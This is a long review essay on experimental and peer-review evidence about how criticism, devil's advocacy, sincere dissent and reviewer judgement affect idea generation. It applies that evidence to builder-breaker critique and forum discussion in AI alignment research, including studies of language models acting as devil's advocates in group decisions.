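Popular accounts made the result sound much stronger than it was. A *New Yorker* article by Jonah Lehrer, reposted as *The Problem with Brainstorming*, called the debate groups "the most creative by far" and said they produced nearly 20% more ideas. A reader would naturally assume the comparison was with the groups that followed Osborn's rule. The debate groups produced 5% more ideas than those groups in the American experiment, 15% more in the French one, and 9% more in the two combined, and none of these differences was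 significant. In the US, the groups that followed Osborn's rule produced about 20% more ideas than groups given no instructions, so one could also cite the same study in support of the rule.

The best evidence for debate comes from the totals that include later ideas. When Nemeth and colleagues combined the data from the two countries, people in debate groups had about 9% more ideas in total than people told not to criticise, a significant difference (p < 0.04). The test treated the four people in each group as independent observations, even though most of each person's total was an equal share of the same group's ideas. This makes the result look more certain than it is. The researchers also counted ideas without rating them, so the study can't show that debate made the ideas better.

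The result still gives a reason to doubt Osborn. If criticism were as destructive as he feared, groups with explicit permission to criticise should have done clearly worse, and they didn't. Nemeth and colleagues suggested that open permission might make criticism feel less like a personal insult. People may also enjoy doing something normally considered rude. They preferred the explanation that competing views stimulate thought, provided that people really disagree and are not playing a part.

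The first of these explanations fits some reports from alignment research. People who entered ARC's prize contest knew that the organisers would try to break their proposals, and Jacob Falkovich minded Said Achmiz's comments less once he understood that Achmiz was disagreeable on purpose. Someone who posts a sketch without expecting this kind of criticism has not agreed to it.

### Further tests of the rule

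Matthew Feinberg and Charlan Nemeth returned to the traffic problem four years later in *The "Rules" of Brainstorming* (2008), using 141 students in groups of three. Some groups received a sheet headed "Brainstorming Rules" and others one headed "Brainstorming Suggestions". The first item on the sheet either encouraged debate and criticism or forbade them.

This time the groups that were encouraged to criticise produced fewer ideas, 41 on average compared with 46, though the difference was again not significant. Two raters, who didn't know which instructions a group had received, scored every idea for originality and feasibility. On a five-point scale, the best three ideas from each group averaged 3.65 when criticism was encouraged and 3.70 when it wasn't. Encouraging criticism made almost no difference to the best ideas, which probably matter more for alignment than the average idea.

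The heading on the sheet had a larger effect. The best ideas averaged 3.76 when the advice was labelled as suggestions and 3.60 when it was labelled as rules, a significant difference. Groups with no sheet scored in between and did not differ significantly from either. Feinberg and Nemeth thought the word "rules" might make people think conventionally. If they are right, a forum that orders people to be kind and one that orders them to be ruthless could both discourage unusual ideas. However, changing half a dozen words in a laboratory experiment provides only weak evidence about how to design a forum.

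Henningsen and Henningsen (2022), in *Considering the rules of brainstorming in untrained idea generating groups*, note that Nemeth and colleagues invited groups to criticise but never reported how much the groups did so. Polite students may have ignored the invitation. Henningsen and Henningsen therefore gave 188 students no instructions about criticism, asked them to think of uses for a typewriter, and had them describe afterwards how their group had behaved.

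Students who thought their group had held back from evaluating ideas contributed slightly more of them, but the relationship was not significant (p = 0.087). Building on other people's ideas was the only one of Osborn's four rules that clearly predicted how many ideas a student contributed. Each extra point on a six-point scale of building went with about one more idea, and the average student contributed seven. Part of this relationship may come from how the researchers counted ideas. They treated any slight variation as new, so using a typewriter as a helmet and using it as a football helmet counted as two ideas. People who modify each other's suggestions will therefore score well even if they never think of anything very different.

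The result nonetheless suggests that comparing criticism with silence leaves out the possibility that a commenter names a flaw and then suggests a repair, as the builder and breaker do when they cooperate. None of these experiments distinguished criticism that only names a flaw from criticism that also helps to fix it.

### Cooperation and competition

Jared Curhan, who studies negotiation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was surprised by a *New Yorker* article reporting that criticism might help creativity, and he and two colleagues set out to learn when it would. For *Cooperative Criticism* (Curhan, Labuzova and Mehta, 2021), they ran 100 brainstorming sessions about MIT's controversial building expansion into Kendall Square in Cambridge, Massachusetts. More than 400 people took part, including local residents, university staff and students. They had opinions about housing,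 commercial development and gentrification, and the researchers told them that the project's planners would see their ideas.

Each group had 20 minutes. According to Walsh's *Should we allow criticism while brainstorming?*, the researchers told about half the groups to be careful not to criticise, because experts had long considered it bad for brainstorming. They told the others that recent studies suggested otherwise and to feel free to criticise each other's ideas. Some groups only had to produce ideas, which the researchers considered a cooperative task. Others also had to choose one idea to highlight as the most promising, so members competed to have their own chosen.

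Permission to criticise had opposite effects in cooperative and competitive groups. Cooperative groups produced 16% more ideas when allowed to criticise, and experts in urban planning rated the ideas 17% more creative. Competitive groups produced 16% fewer, and the experts rated them 23% less creative. Cooperative groups that were free to criticise did best overall. Conflict may explain the difference, because session transcripts showed that criticism was associated with more conflict in the competitive groups, where conflict was associated with less creativity, but not in the cooperative groups.

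The competitive groups also differed in that their members expected to choose a winner as well as generate ideas. They may have used criticism to settle that choice early, which would have reduced the number of ideas even without hostility. Their criticism may also have been harsher or less useful.

A second experiment dealt with both possibilities. Participants read about a wage dispute in which a union expected company profits to rise and management expected them to fall. They imagined discussing it with either another union member or a management representative, and some learned that this person had criticised their proposal. The criticism was the same whichever side the person was on. The researchers then looked for one creative solution, a contract whose terms depended on future profits. For example, workers might receive a 9% rise if profits went up and 3% if they went down, which each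 side could accept because it expected its own forecast to be right.

The Program on Negotiation reports that criticism from a fellow union member made participants about twice as likely to propose such a contract, while the same criticism from management made them somewhat less likely to. The participants only imagined the conversation, but this is good evidence that people use an objection differently depending on who they think the critic works for.

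Competition can't fully explain the earlier results. Feinberg and Nemeth's groups had no rival aims and no winner to choose, yet encouraging them to criticise did not help. Curhan's participants cared about the problem and knew a lot about it, so their criticism may have been more informative. That would make the Cambridge experiment the closer match to alignment research, but nobody has run the same comparison with experts solving a technical problem.

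Alignment researchers share a goal, since they would all benefit if someone found a way to make AI systems safe, but they also compete for grants, jobs and readers. ARC could pay every entrant whose ELK strategy met its standard, which gave entrants less reason to attack each other than a single prize would have. A forum that ranks posts by votes, or a funder that asks applicants to comment on rival applications, is closer to the condition in which criticism did harm. The Cambridge results suggest that the shared aim in Demski's version of the builder-breaker game may help people use a counterexample, and that this benefit could disappear when players believe only one of them will get the credit.

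### What the criticism is about, and who gives it

Competition may make an objection feel like an attack on the person who had the idea, and some critics do attack the person openly. *Conflict and creativity in groups* (2009), an experiment in the *Journal of Social Issues*, compared groups that received negative comments about an idea, negative comments about the person who suggested it, or no negative comments. The groups that received negative comments about the idea were the most creative, and their members were the most satisfied.

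This finding is relevant to the earlier example of two replies to a plan for making an AI model honest. The clause "anyone who had done the reading would know" was about the author and offered nothing to help repair the plan. If the experiment is a good guide, the field would lose no information if the clause were removed, and the author might be more likely to keep working. The experiment also suggests that avoiding criticism altogether would be a poor remedy, because groups without criticism did worse than groups whose critics kept to the subject.

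Criticism of an idea is harder to separate from criticism of its author in practice. An author may have spent a year on one proposal and be known for little else, so "this approach can't work" sounds like a judgment of the author too. Even a comment entirely about the idea can leave an author with hours of work, as Habryka complained. The experiment looked at the target of the criticism and did not test the effect of its quantity.

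The critic's position also matters. Previous studies had found that negative feedback sometimes increased creativity, sometimes reduced it and sometimes had no effect. In *Does Negative Feedback Benefit (or Harm) Recipient Creativity?*, Kim and Kim (2020) suggested that the effect might depend on the critic's rank relative to the recipient's. They studied 225 people in creative jobs, such as product development and marketing, at a health food company in Korea. They then ran an experiment in which 365 North American students played supervisors, subordinates or colleagues of equal rank and received negative feedback.

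Negative feedback from subordinates made supervisors more creative, but negative feedback from a supervisor or peer tended to make people less creative. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Criticism and creativity* (2020), supervisors criticized by subordinates focused on fixing the problem, while people criticized by supervisors or peers were more likely to feel threatened. Kim and Kim recommended that supervisors hold back criticism in the middle of a creative task, and that companies compare people's work with their own earlier work rather than a colleague's.

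A field study of one company can't rule out that supervisors whose staff feel free to criticise them may already be better at taking advice. The experiment with assigned roles makes that explanation less likely, although a student playing a supervisor for an hour has little actual power. An ordinary forum commenter also has no control over an author's salary, but some senior alignment researchers advise funders or choose whom to hire, and a newcomer could reasonably feel threatened by a dismissive comment from one of them.

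This would make criticism least useful when experienced people assess a beginner's idea, which is probably when it is most common. Christiano's standing in the field may be one more reason he could turn objections to debate and ELK into new work.

### How much twenty minutes can show

All these studies measured how many ideas people offered, how creative raters found them, or both. None tested whether the ideas worked. McGlynn, McGurk and colleagues (2004), in *Brainstorming and task performance in groups constrained by evidence*, observed that most brainstorming researchers count and score ideas but do nothing further with them. They had groups brainstorm while trying to discover a rule, a task closer to research because an idea can turn out to be wrong.

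That difference affects the purpose of criticism. A new bus lane may still be worth trying after a critic objects that it would be expensive or unpopular, whereas a single counterexample can make an alignment proposal fail completely. Critics in the traffic experiments had almost no opportunity to save a group from the consequences of wrongly accepting an idea, because nobody was going to build anything or spend a year on it. The experiments therefore leave out the main benefit that defenders of harsh criticism claim for it.

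The brainstorming experiments also miss much of the harm that criticism might do. Participants had to stay until the session ended, whereas a researcher can abandon a draft, change subject or leave the field, and a count of ideas per session would not capture that loss. A group discussing traffic could answer a critic in a few seconds, but researchers took years to work out whether an objection to debate, an AI safety proposal, was fatal. Participants' remarks also did not go on a permanent public record.

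Short sessions may give a misleading picture even of ordinary groups. Henningsen and Henningsen cite their own earlier study, in which the advantage of people working alone, measured in total ideas, did not last long, and an experiment by Nijstad and colleagues in which groups were more likely than individuals to persist with a task. Most of the participants were also strangers to each other. Levine, Heuett and Reno (2017), in *Re‐Operationalizing Established Groups in Brainstorming*, raise the concern that established groups may produce different numbers of ideas from newly formed ones. Colleagues who have worked together for a year know whether a blunt remark is friendly, and the Cambridge experiment suggests that knowing this could change the remark's effect.

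The effect of expecting judgement seems the most likely to carry over to longer work, because it only requires an author to imagine an audience. It might grow, since an author has months to imagine the comments. But someone who works on a problem for months also has time to recover from a discouraging remark, fix the idea and try again, which nobody could do in 20 minutes. To find out which matters more, researchers could give teams a technical problem whose answer is known but takes weeks to find, introduce critics at the start for some teams and halfway through for others, and then check which teams had the right idea and dropped it.

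## Experiments on devil's advocates and sincere dissent

Since the 1960s, management researchers and psychologists have studied whether organised opposition to a plan leads to a better decision. These studies match a breaker's situation more closely than brainstorming studies do, because a breaker starts with an existing plan. Brainstorming groups start with only a problem, so researchers judge them by the ideas they produce.

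### Attacking a plan or proposing another

Most of the management studies compare two or all three of devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry, and consensus. Suppose a planning team recommends building a factory because it expects demand to grow. In devil's advocacy, a critic attacks the recommendation and its assumptions, whatever the critic personally believes, and doesn't have to offer anything better. In dialectical inquiry, the critic starts from opposite assumptions, for example that demand will fall, and argues for a counter-plan such as renting space. In the consensus approach, nobody is assigned to object, and the members talk until they reach a decision they can all accept. Builder-breaker is closest to devil's advocacy, since a breaker needs only a counterexample.

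Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy and consensus in a 1986 laboratory study, *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*. Groups that used either adversarial procedure made better recommendations than consensus groups and based them on better assumptions. Dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were more eager to keep working together.

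That dissatisfaction does little harm in a laboratory, where the group breaks up afterwards, but someone developing a proposal may become discouraged and stop repairing it. An experiment that scores a single decision can therefore show the benefit of opposition and miss some of the harm.

In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) used new data to investigate why adversarial procedures helped. They compared the quality of each group's recommendations and assumptions with the average quality of those its members produced individually. Groups that used an adversarial procedure did significantly better than their average member, but consensus groups did not. Opposition seems to have helped groups use what their more capable members knew.

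Group members don't always dislike being opposed. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) describes two experiments in which business undergraduates and experienced managers played a management game. Dialectical inquiry left their simulated companies better placed for the long term than either of the other procedures did, and participants were more satisfied with it. Perhaps an objection is easier to accept when it comes with an alternative. But requiring critics to supply one would be harmful in alignment research. The human simulator was a correct objection to the ELK strategies it defeated, even though nobody had a worst-case solution to offer in their place.

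Many other experiments compared the adversarial procedures with the expert approach, in which managers base a decision on analyses and proposals from specialist staff. In a 1990 meta-analysis of such experiments, Charles Schwenk found clearer support for devil's advocacy over the expert approach than for dialectical inquiry over it. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk summarise past research as showing that both procedures do better than the expert approach.

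The expert approach is a weak baseline because someone who receives a plan and a critique has more to think about than someone who receives only the plan, so the critique might help simply by adding information. In some of these experiments, participants also never met a critic, so they could not reply and had no reputation to protect. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* presented the experts' advice, the devil's advocacy or the dialectical inquiry in writing or on videotape, and then asked people to recommend a strategy for a company. The comparison with consensus groups is more relevant to alignment researchers, who already discuss each other's plans and want to know whether someone should argue against those plans.

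*Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) covers 52 studies from the 50 years after Richard Mason's original work on dialectical inquiry. The experiments, mostly with students, favoured devil's advocacy, but the case and field studies, mostly with practising managers, supported dialectical inquiry. Fjermestad points out that the managers had leaders and the experimental groups did not. The field studies are also weaker evidence of cause, because a company that tries dialectical inquiry can't find out what it would have decided without it.

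### Role-played and sincere opposition

A devil's advocate may argue against a plan without believing the argument, whereas a sincere dissenter holds the opposing view. In 1998 Charlan Nemeth, who later ran the traffic experiments on brainstorming, began testing whether people respond differently to the two. Her account of the work appears in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

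In the first experiment, four people sat at a table divided by partitions and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing from eight ranges that rose in steps of $75,000. Nemeth knew from earlier testing that everyone would favour a low figure, and all chose less than $150,000. The messages each person saw from the others were scripted. In some groups, all three supposed colleagues agreed with the participant. In others, one argued for high compensation, either as a personal opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were the same in both cases.

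Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers separated participants' own thoughts from paraphrases of the case or of other people's comments, and noted which side each thought supported. Participants who had faced sincere dissent generated the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides fairly evenly. Those who had faced the devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting the position they already held.

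Nemeth concludes that role-played opposition can make people more convinced that they were right. They may rehearse answers to a critic they don't need to take seriously. But she reports only that the devil's advocate produced more one-sided thinking than the sincere dissenter did. This doesn't show that people would have been more open-minded with no opposition at all.

The second experiment tested whether a devil's advocate would do better if the others knew she believed her own argument. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and one member of each group was an accomplice typing from a script. She played either a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to agree with the majority, and one known to believe what she had been asked to argue. The participants then wrote down as many solutions to the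 problem as they could.

Only sincere dissent led people to produce more solutions, and more creative ones. The three devil's advocates did not differ from one another on any measure. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, likewise report that the sincere dissenter was superior to all three. One advocate was known to believe her case and used the same words as the sincere dissenter. The only difference was that someone had asked her to argue it, which was apparently enough to remove the benefit.

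Nemeth suggests that people treat role-players differently because they can't persuade someone who is playing a part, and because playing a part takes no courage. According to Feinberg and Nemeth, courage might matter because when someone risks rejection by disagreeing openly, the others wonder why and examine the issue from all sides as they look for an explanation. If this is right, it also explains why the advocate's known belief didn't help. Her colleagues could already attribute what she said to the experimenter's instructions.

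In their 2004 paper, Nemeth and colleagues argue that any disagreement makes people think more, but that a majority and a minority make them think differently. People who find that the majority disagrees with them look for information that supports the majority, copy its strategy and tend to adopt its view. A minority puts less pressure on people to conform, so they consider several possibilities, including the minority's. A dissenter can therefore help the group even when wrong. In earlier experiments that the paper cites, people exposed to minority views searched for information on all sides and found solutions they would otherwise have missed.

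Work by other researchers provides some support. *The dissemination of critical unshared information* (2002) used a task called a hidden profile, in which each member of a group knows facts that the others don't and the group can find the best option only by combining them. Groups with a dissenting minority used more of these unshared facts, but their decisions showed only part of the expected improvement. Groups in which every member preferred a different option used more of the facts and made better decisions than groups with a simple minority.

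Nemeth's results may be compatible with the 1986 study, in which devil's advocacy improved decisions, because the two measured different things. The management groups had to revise a plan after debating it, and a critic can expose a bad assumption even if listeners think the critic is only playing a role. Nemeth measured how widely people thought and how many solutions they found afterwards. Assigned opposition might therefore be fairly good at preventing false acceptance but poor at prompting people to look for the repairs that prevent false rejection. No experiment has tested this directly.

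Nemeth's experiments may also have made devil's advocates look more effective than they usually are, because the role-players followed fixed scripts and could not ease off. In ordinary meetings, according to *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract in Business Standard, devil's advocates often fail to challenge the consensus vigorously because they have little to gain by doing so. The extract recommends that groups encourage real disagreement instead, for example by giving roles to experts who know different things.

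### Is a breaker a devil's advocate?

A breaker attacks a proposal because the method requires it, but often also believes the objection. Christiano, for instance, thought his failure story about training on human ratings was pretty likely to come true eventually. The closest match in Nemeth's second experiment is the devil's advocate who everyone knew believed her case, and she did no better than the other advocates. So even if a breaker says "I really do think this fails", the builder may still treat the objection as part of the breaker's role.

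Breakers have more freedom than that advocate had. They usually volunteer, and they choose their own objections. They can also change their minds when the builder refutes a counterexample, so one of Nemeth's explanations, that nobody can persuade a role-player, applies less to breakers. When one person plays both parts, as Christiano often does, there is no colleague whose sincerity could be in doubt, so these experiments provide little evidence about that case.

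Most critics on a forum are sincere dissenters with no assigned role. But if a critic questions every post, readers may stop seeing the objections as sincere. They can attribute the latest one to the critic's habit, much as participants could attribute a devil's advocate's objections to the experimenter's instruction, and may no longer ask whether this particular proposal has a problem.

The injury case carries over only in part because it involved a different kind of disagreement. No argument can prove that pain is worth $100,000 and not $500,000, so people naturally ask how strongly the other person believes in their figure. But a builder can check a counterexample without knowing what the breaker believes. The human simulator would have been just as sound an objection to the first vault strategy if a breaker had raised it as a joke. Sincerity should matter more to what the builder does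 next, such as defending the proposal or looking for a different approach.

Nemeth's dissenters were also outnumbered three to one, whereas critics of an unusual proposal may outnumber its only supporter, the author. If five experienced researchers sincerely reply that the proposal can't work, they are the majority. In Nemeth's theory, their agreement would lead readers, and perhaps the author, to see the problem as they do. A sixth researcher who thinks the proposal could be repaired, and says so, would be the most likely to widen the discussion. To get the benefits of dissent, a forum may therefore need people who defend unpopular proposals as much as people who attack them.

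The 1986 result about assumptions applies well to breakers, who also try to expose what a plan takes for granted. Dialectical inquiry did better than devil's advocacy on this measure, so a breaker who can sketch a rival approach might uncover assumptions that a counterexample alone would miss. The drop in satisfaction probably carries over too, and it could be larger for someone who has spent months on a proposal than for someone given a business case that day.

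This research does not show when a community should criticise an idea. The researchers compared different kinds of opposition to a plan, but did not test whether opposing a rough sketch has different effects from opposing a developed version. Like the traffic experiments, the management studies dealt mainly with plans that can survive a sound objection.

### Language models as devil's advocates

A language model doesn't hold an opposing view the way a colleague does and risks nothing by disagreeing, so Nemeth's results would suggest that it makes a poor dissenter. Researchers have tried using one anyway because it is cheap and always available. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) designed a devil's advocate for groups already making decisions with AI help.

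*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested a model in groups with unequal power. The study divided 48 people into 12 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors believed they would decide whether the junior received a bonus. Each group discussed whom to promote or which contractor to hire, once without AI and once with a model that questioned the emerging consensus about every eight messages. The instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a more ambitious one.

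On a seven-point scale, average satisfaction with the decision rose from 5.31 without the model to 5.89 with it, and from 4.08 to 4.96 among juniors. Both seniors and juniors were significantly more satisfied. Psychological safety, the feeling that one can disagree without being punished, rose from 5.38 to 5.65, but this change was not significant. The model did not significantly increase the mental effort people reported.

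*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment, with 96 people in 24 groups, that added a second design. In this design, the junior could privately send the model an objection, which the model reworded and posted as its own among its other counterarguments. The seniors couldn't tell which of the model's messages had come from a person. The researchers expected this to make juniors feel safer.

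| Juniors' average rating, out of 7 | No AI | AI makes its own counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Overall experience of the discussion | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors felt less safe when the model relayed their views, apparently because they watched the group dismiss those views. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." By hiding who was dissenting, the design also hid the fact that a real person disagreed. Nemeth thinks knowing this is what makes dissent effective. When the model presented only its own arguments, some juniors felt less alone in disagreeing, which may be why they enjoyed those discussions more.

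The 2025 and 2026 results are probably not independent. Juniors who faced the model's own counterarguments have the same average psychological safety (4.08) and standard deviation (2.15) in both papers, so the larger experiment seems to include the earlier groups. There were also only 24 juniors in all. Because the tasks had no correct answer, neither paper can show whether the model improved decisions. Groups in the larger experiment still chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time.

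In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) ran a hidden-profile experiment that did have a correct answer. They asked 138 groups of three strangers to discuss three candidates for an academic post by text chat and choose the best one. Each person's information pointed to a different candidate. In two thirds of the groups, a language model followed the discussion and decided when to step in. It could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member to speak, or play devil's advocate if the group seemed to be agreeing too fast. It had no access to the candidates' ratings or the correct answer.

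All three members chose the best candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without the model (32.6%) and in 52 of the 92 groups with it (56.5%). The rate was the same whether the model wrote to the whole group or privately to each member. Most participants saw at least one devil's advocate message, but nearly all saw a summary and some also received encouragement to speak, so the experiment can't show how much the devil's advocacy contributed.

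The scoring makes it even harder to judge how much the devil's advocate contributed. A group succeeded only if its vote was unanimous, and groups with the model were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the gain may have come from persuading the last member to accept an answer the other two had already found, which is not a devil's advocate's role. These groups also began with three different preferences. A builder who has worked on one proposal for months is more like a group that has already settled on a candidate, and Córdova and colleagues note that a shared wrong preference at the start would make the task harder.

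A language model may be more useful to an alignment researcher as a private critic than as a voice in a group. An author who asks one to attack a draft doesn't have to worry about an audience or about disappointing a colleague, and can fix the obvious flaws before anyone else reads it. The author can also dismiss the objections as easily as the seniors did, but that would be a mistake if the model has found a real counterexample, because the author can check it regardless of its source.

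## What peer review records show about early judgement

The experiments on dissent ended within hours, and few of them had a right answer that a group could miss. Peer review, in which experts judge papers or grant applications in their own field, provides a much longer record. Journals and funding agencies keep their reviewers' scores, so researchers can compare them years later with what became of the work.

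Studies of peer review usually measure success in citations, which are a poor guide to whether a safety idea works. An alignment proposal could collect hundreds of citations because people keep finding new flaws in it, and a plan that fails only on systems more capable than today's would look successful until those systems exist.

### How well reviewers pick successful work

Clancy, in *What does peer review know?*, concludes that reviewers' scores contain some information, though not much. The largest study he describes, published by Danielle Li and Leila Agha in 2015, looked at more than 130,000 projects that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. Li and Agha compared projects in the same field and year whose leaders had similar records. Projects with scores about ten percentile points worse earned about 15% fewer citations.

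The scores were most informative among the very best proposals. A top-scoring proposal was about twice as likely as one at the 10th percentile to produce a paper in the most cited 0.1%. Clancy doesn't find this impressive, since very accurate reviewers might have achieved a ratio more like ten to one. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reanalysed the data in 2016 and argued that the scores predicted nothing outside the top few percent. Clancy suspects their answer differed because they used raw citation counts, which a few very highly cited papers can dominate. He prefers Li and Agha's method.

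Li and Agha studied only funded projects, so they couldn't see what the NIH lost by rejecting the others. The 2009 US stimulus bill made a partial answer possible, because the NIH spent $1.7 billion of the money on research it would not normally have funded. Clancy reports that Park, Lee and Kim compared these projects with normally funded ones. The normally funded projects produced 13% more publications, and 7% of them led to a paper in the most cited 5%, compared with 4% of the stimulus projects.

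The reviewers had therefore ranked the two groups in the right order. However, if a funder received 100 proposals of each kind and supported only the better-scored hundred, it would get seven highly cited papers and miss four. Few people would call those reviewers incompetent, but they would have turned away more than a third of the best work because good and bad proposals looked so much alike.

Li and Agha also noticed that NIH staff occasionally funded a proposal despite a very bad score. These exceptions made up about 1% of the grants and did better than expected from their scores. A funder can apparently recover some false rejections by sometimes letting an informed person overrule the reviewers.

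#### What three medical journals turned away

Siler, Lee and Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. The journals published 62 of them. Another 757 appeared elsewhere, and the remaining 189 either changed radically or disappeared. Among rejected papers that had gone to reviewers, those with better reviews later received more citations, but the correlation was weak.

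The most quoted result is that, of the 15 papers that became the most cited, the journals accepted only the 15th. But the journals rejected nearly everything, so if they had drawn their 62 papers by lottery from the 819 that were eventually published, they could still have expected to get only about one of the top 15. Of all the manuscripts, 77% were desk-rejected by at least one journal, meaning that its editors turned them down without sending them to reviewers. The same happened to 12 of the top 15, or 80%. The editors showed neither special hostility to the papers that later became famous nor any ability to recognise them. Some of these rejections were about fit, since a clinical journal may turn down an excellent laboratory study because its readers are doctors.

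Most rejected papers did not later prove successful. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* tracked rejected manuscripts to the journals that later published them. On average, they earned about 40% as many citations as the median paper in their new journal. This kind of judgement removes a lot of weak work but still misses outstanding papers, much as copying did among Louis and Dubova's simulated scientists.

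Clancy describes Card and DellaVigna's data on about 30,000 submissions to four leading economics journals. Even among rejected papers, those with better reviews later received more citations. This helps address the concern that publication in a famous journal itself attracts citations, which could make reviewers' predictions partly self-fulfilling. Card and DellaVigna could check this because economists usually post drafts before publication.

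Reviewers may also be judging whether a paper is sound rather than how much it will be used. Teplitskiy and Bakanic, cited by Clancy, studied 167 articles that a leading sociology journal published in the 1970s and found no significant relationship between review scores and later citations. The reviewers had written mostly about whether the argument was sound. Only about 6% of their negative comments concerned the choice of topic, although the topic probably has a large effect on how many people use a paper. A breaker likewise asks whether a proposal fails, and can be right about that without judging how useful its better parts might become.

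### How much depends on who reads it

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has twice tested whether separate committees would make the same decisions about the same papers. In 2014 the organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 166 papers to two committees, which disagreed about 43 of them, roughly a quarter. Because both committees rejected most papers, this meant that each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. A larger repeat of the experiment in 2021 gave a similar result.

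Cortes and Lawrence later looked up what had happened to the 2014 submissions and reported in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that reviewers' scores predicted citations among the rejected papers but not among the accepted ones. They concluded that the conference had been good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones. Li and Agha found nearly the reverse at the NIH, where scores separated the best proposals from the merely good but did little to predict which projects would produce rarely cited papers. Li and Agha's data began after the NIH's reviewers had screened out the weakest applications, which may explain part of the difference.

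*Checkability and the Editorial Gate*, an article on desk rejection, describes a test in which several editors of one journal independently made quick screening decisions on the same submissions. Their agreement was modest, and they differed mainly over subjective criteria such as novelty and likely interest.

If one experienced reader dismisses a sketch as unpromising, that is weak evidence against it, because a second might well like it. A counterexample is stronger evidence, because the second reader can check it.

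### Expertise and novelty

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) found that reviewers were less favourable to work in the subjects they knew best. They worked with an American medical school that was inviting ideas for research on hormone-related diseases. The school wanted hypotheses and approaches at this stage, not full research plans, so the 150 submissions, which averaged about six pages, were closer to sketches of alignment ideas than most grant applications are.

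The researchers recruited 142 accomplished medical scientists, some of whom had never published on these diseases, and randomly assigned each of them 15 proposals. The reviewers didn't know who had written a proposal or who else was reviewing it. They scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for its likely effect on patients, care or research.

Boudreau and colleagues measured how close a reviewer's work was to a proposal by comparing the standard medical keywords for the proposal with those for the reviewer's own papers. The most distant reviewers gave scores about one point higher than the closest reviewers, even after the researchers adjusted for differences between proposals and for some reviewers being generally stricter. The researchers had assigned the proposals at random, so the difference can't be due to specialists receiving worse ones. If the school had relied on each proposal's closest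 expert instead of the average of all its reviewers, a typical proposal would have moved about 32 places in the ranking of 150.

Specialists may give lower scores because they see more of a proposal's flaws. Boudreau and colleagues favoured this explanation and found little sign that reviewers were marking down rivals. Scores fell steadily as proposals got closer to a reviewer's own expertise, with no sudden drop for those that competed most directly with the reviewer's work. But the researchers had no measure of the proposals' true quality, so they couldn't show that the specialists' lower scores were more accurate. Funders can still use the result, because an alignment proposal reviewed by specialists may score lower than one reviewed by generalists without being any worse.

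#### Is there a penalty for new ideas?

Boudreau and colleagues rated a proposal as more novel if it paired keywords that no earlier paper in a database of 21 million had paired. Slightly novel proposals tended to score higher, but the most novel fifth scored markedly lower. The most novel proposal scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel, after the researchers adjusted for the topic, the author's record and features such as the number of references.

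Without those adjustments, the drop was only about a quarter of a point and could easily have been chance. Boudreau and colleagues regard the adjusted figure as more trustworthy because it compares similar proposals, and adding further controls didn't weaken it. But experimenters can't randomly assign novelty to proposals as they can reviewers, and the estimate uses only submissions from inside the university. Boudreau and colleagues also acknowledge that very novel proposals may be worse on average, in which case a lower score would be a sensible forecast rather than a prejudice.

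An author with an unusual idea therefore has some reason to expect lower scores, but the evidence that specialists give lower scores is much firmer. The two effects may add up. Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that specialists were especially hard on novel proposals, so a very new idea reviewed by a specialist would probably lose marks both for its novelty and because the reviewer is a specialist.

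Rejection seems to do more lasting damage to a proposal than to a finished paper. Boudreau and colleagues cite earlier research in which authors dropped between a third and a half of their rejected projects. By contrast, about 80% of the manuscripts that the three medical journals rejected appeared somewhere else. Researchers can send a finished paper to another journal in an afternoon, but when a proposal is rejected they still have most of the work to do and often no money for it.

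### Criticism moves reviewers more than praise

Reviewers often see one another's opinions before making a final decision. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) tested how this affects scores by running experiments in two real competitions for medical research funding. The first offered prizes of up to $1,000 for descriptions, at most three pages long, of health problems that computational analysis might help to solve. The second offered grants of up to $50,000 for research on microbes in the human body. In total, 369 reviewers assessed 97 proposals.

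Each reviewer first scored a proposal alone. The researchers then showed reviewers scores from other reviewers, controlling whether these were higher or lower than their own, and let them revise. In both competitions, reviewers lowered their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones.

Suppose one reviewer gives a proposal 8 and another gives it 4, for an average of 6. If, after seeing each other's scores, the first lowers theirs by 1.5 points and the second raises theirs by only half a point, the average falls to 5.5, although neither has learned a new fact about the proposal. A safe proposal that everyone scored 6 stays at 6 and now ranks higher. Lane and colleagues argue that sharing scores therefore favours proposals with few weaknesses over those with the best balance of strengths and weaknesses.

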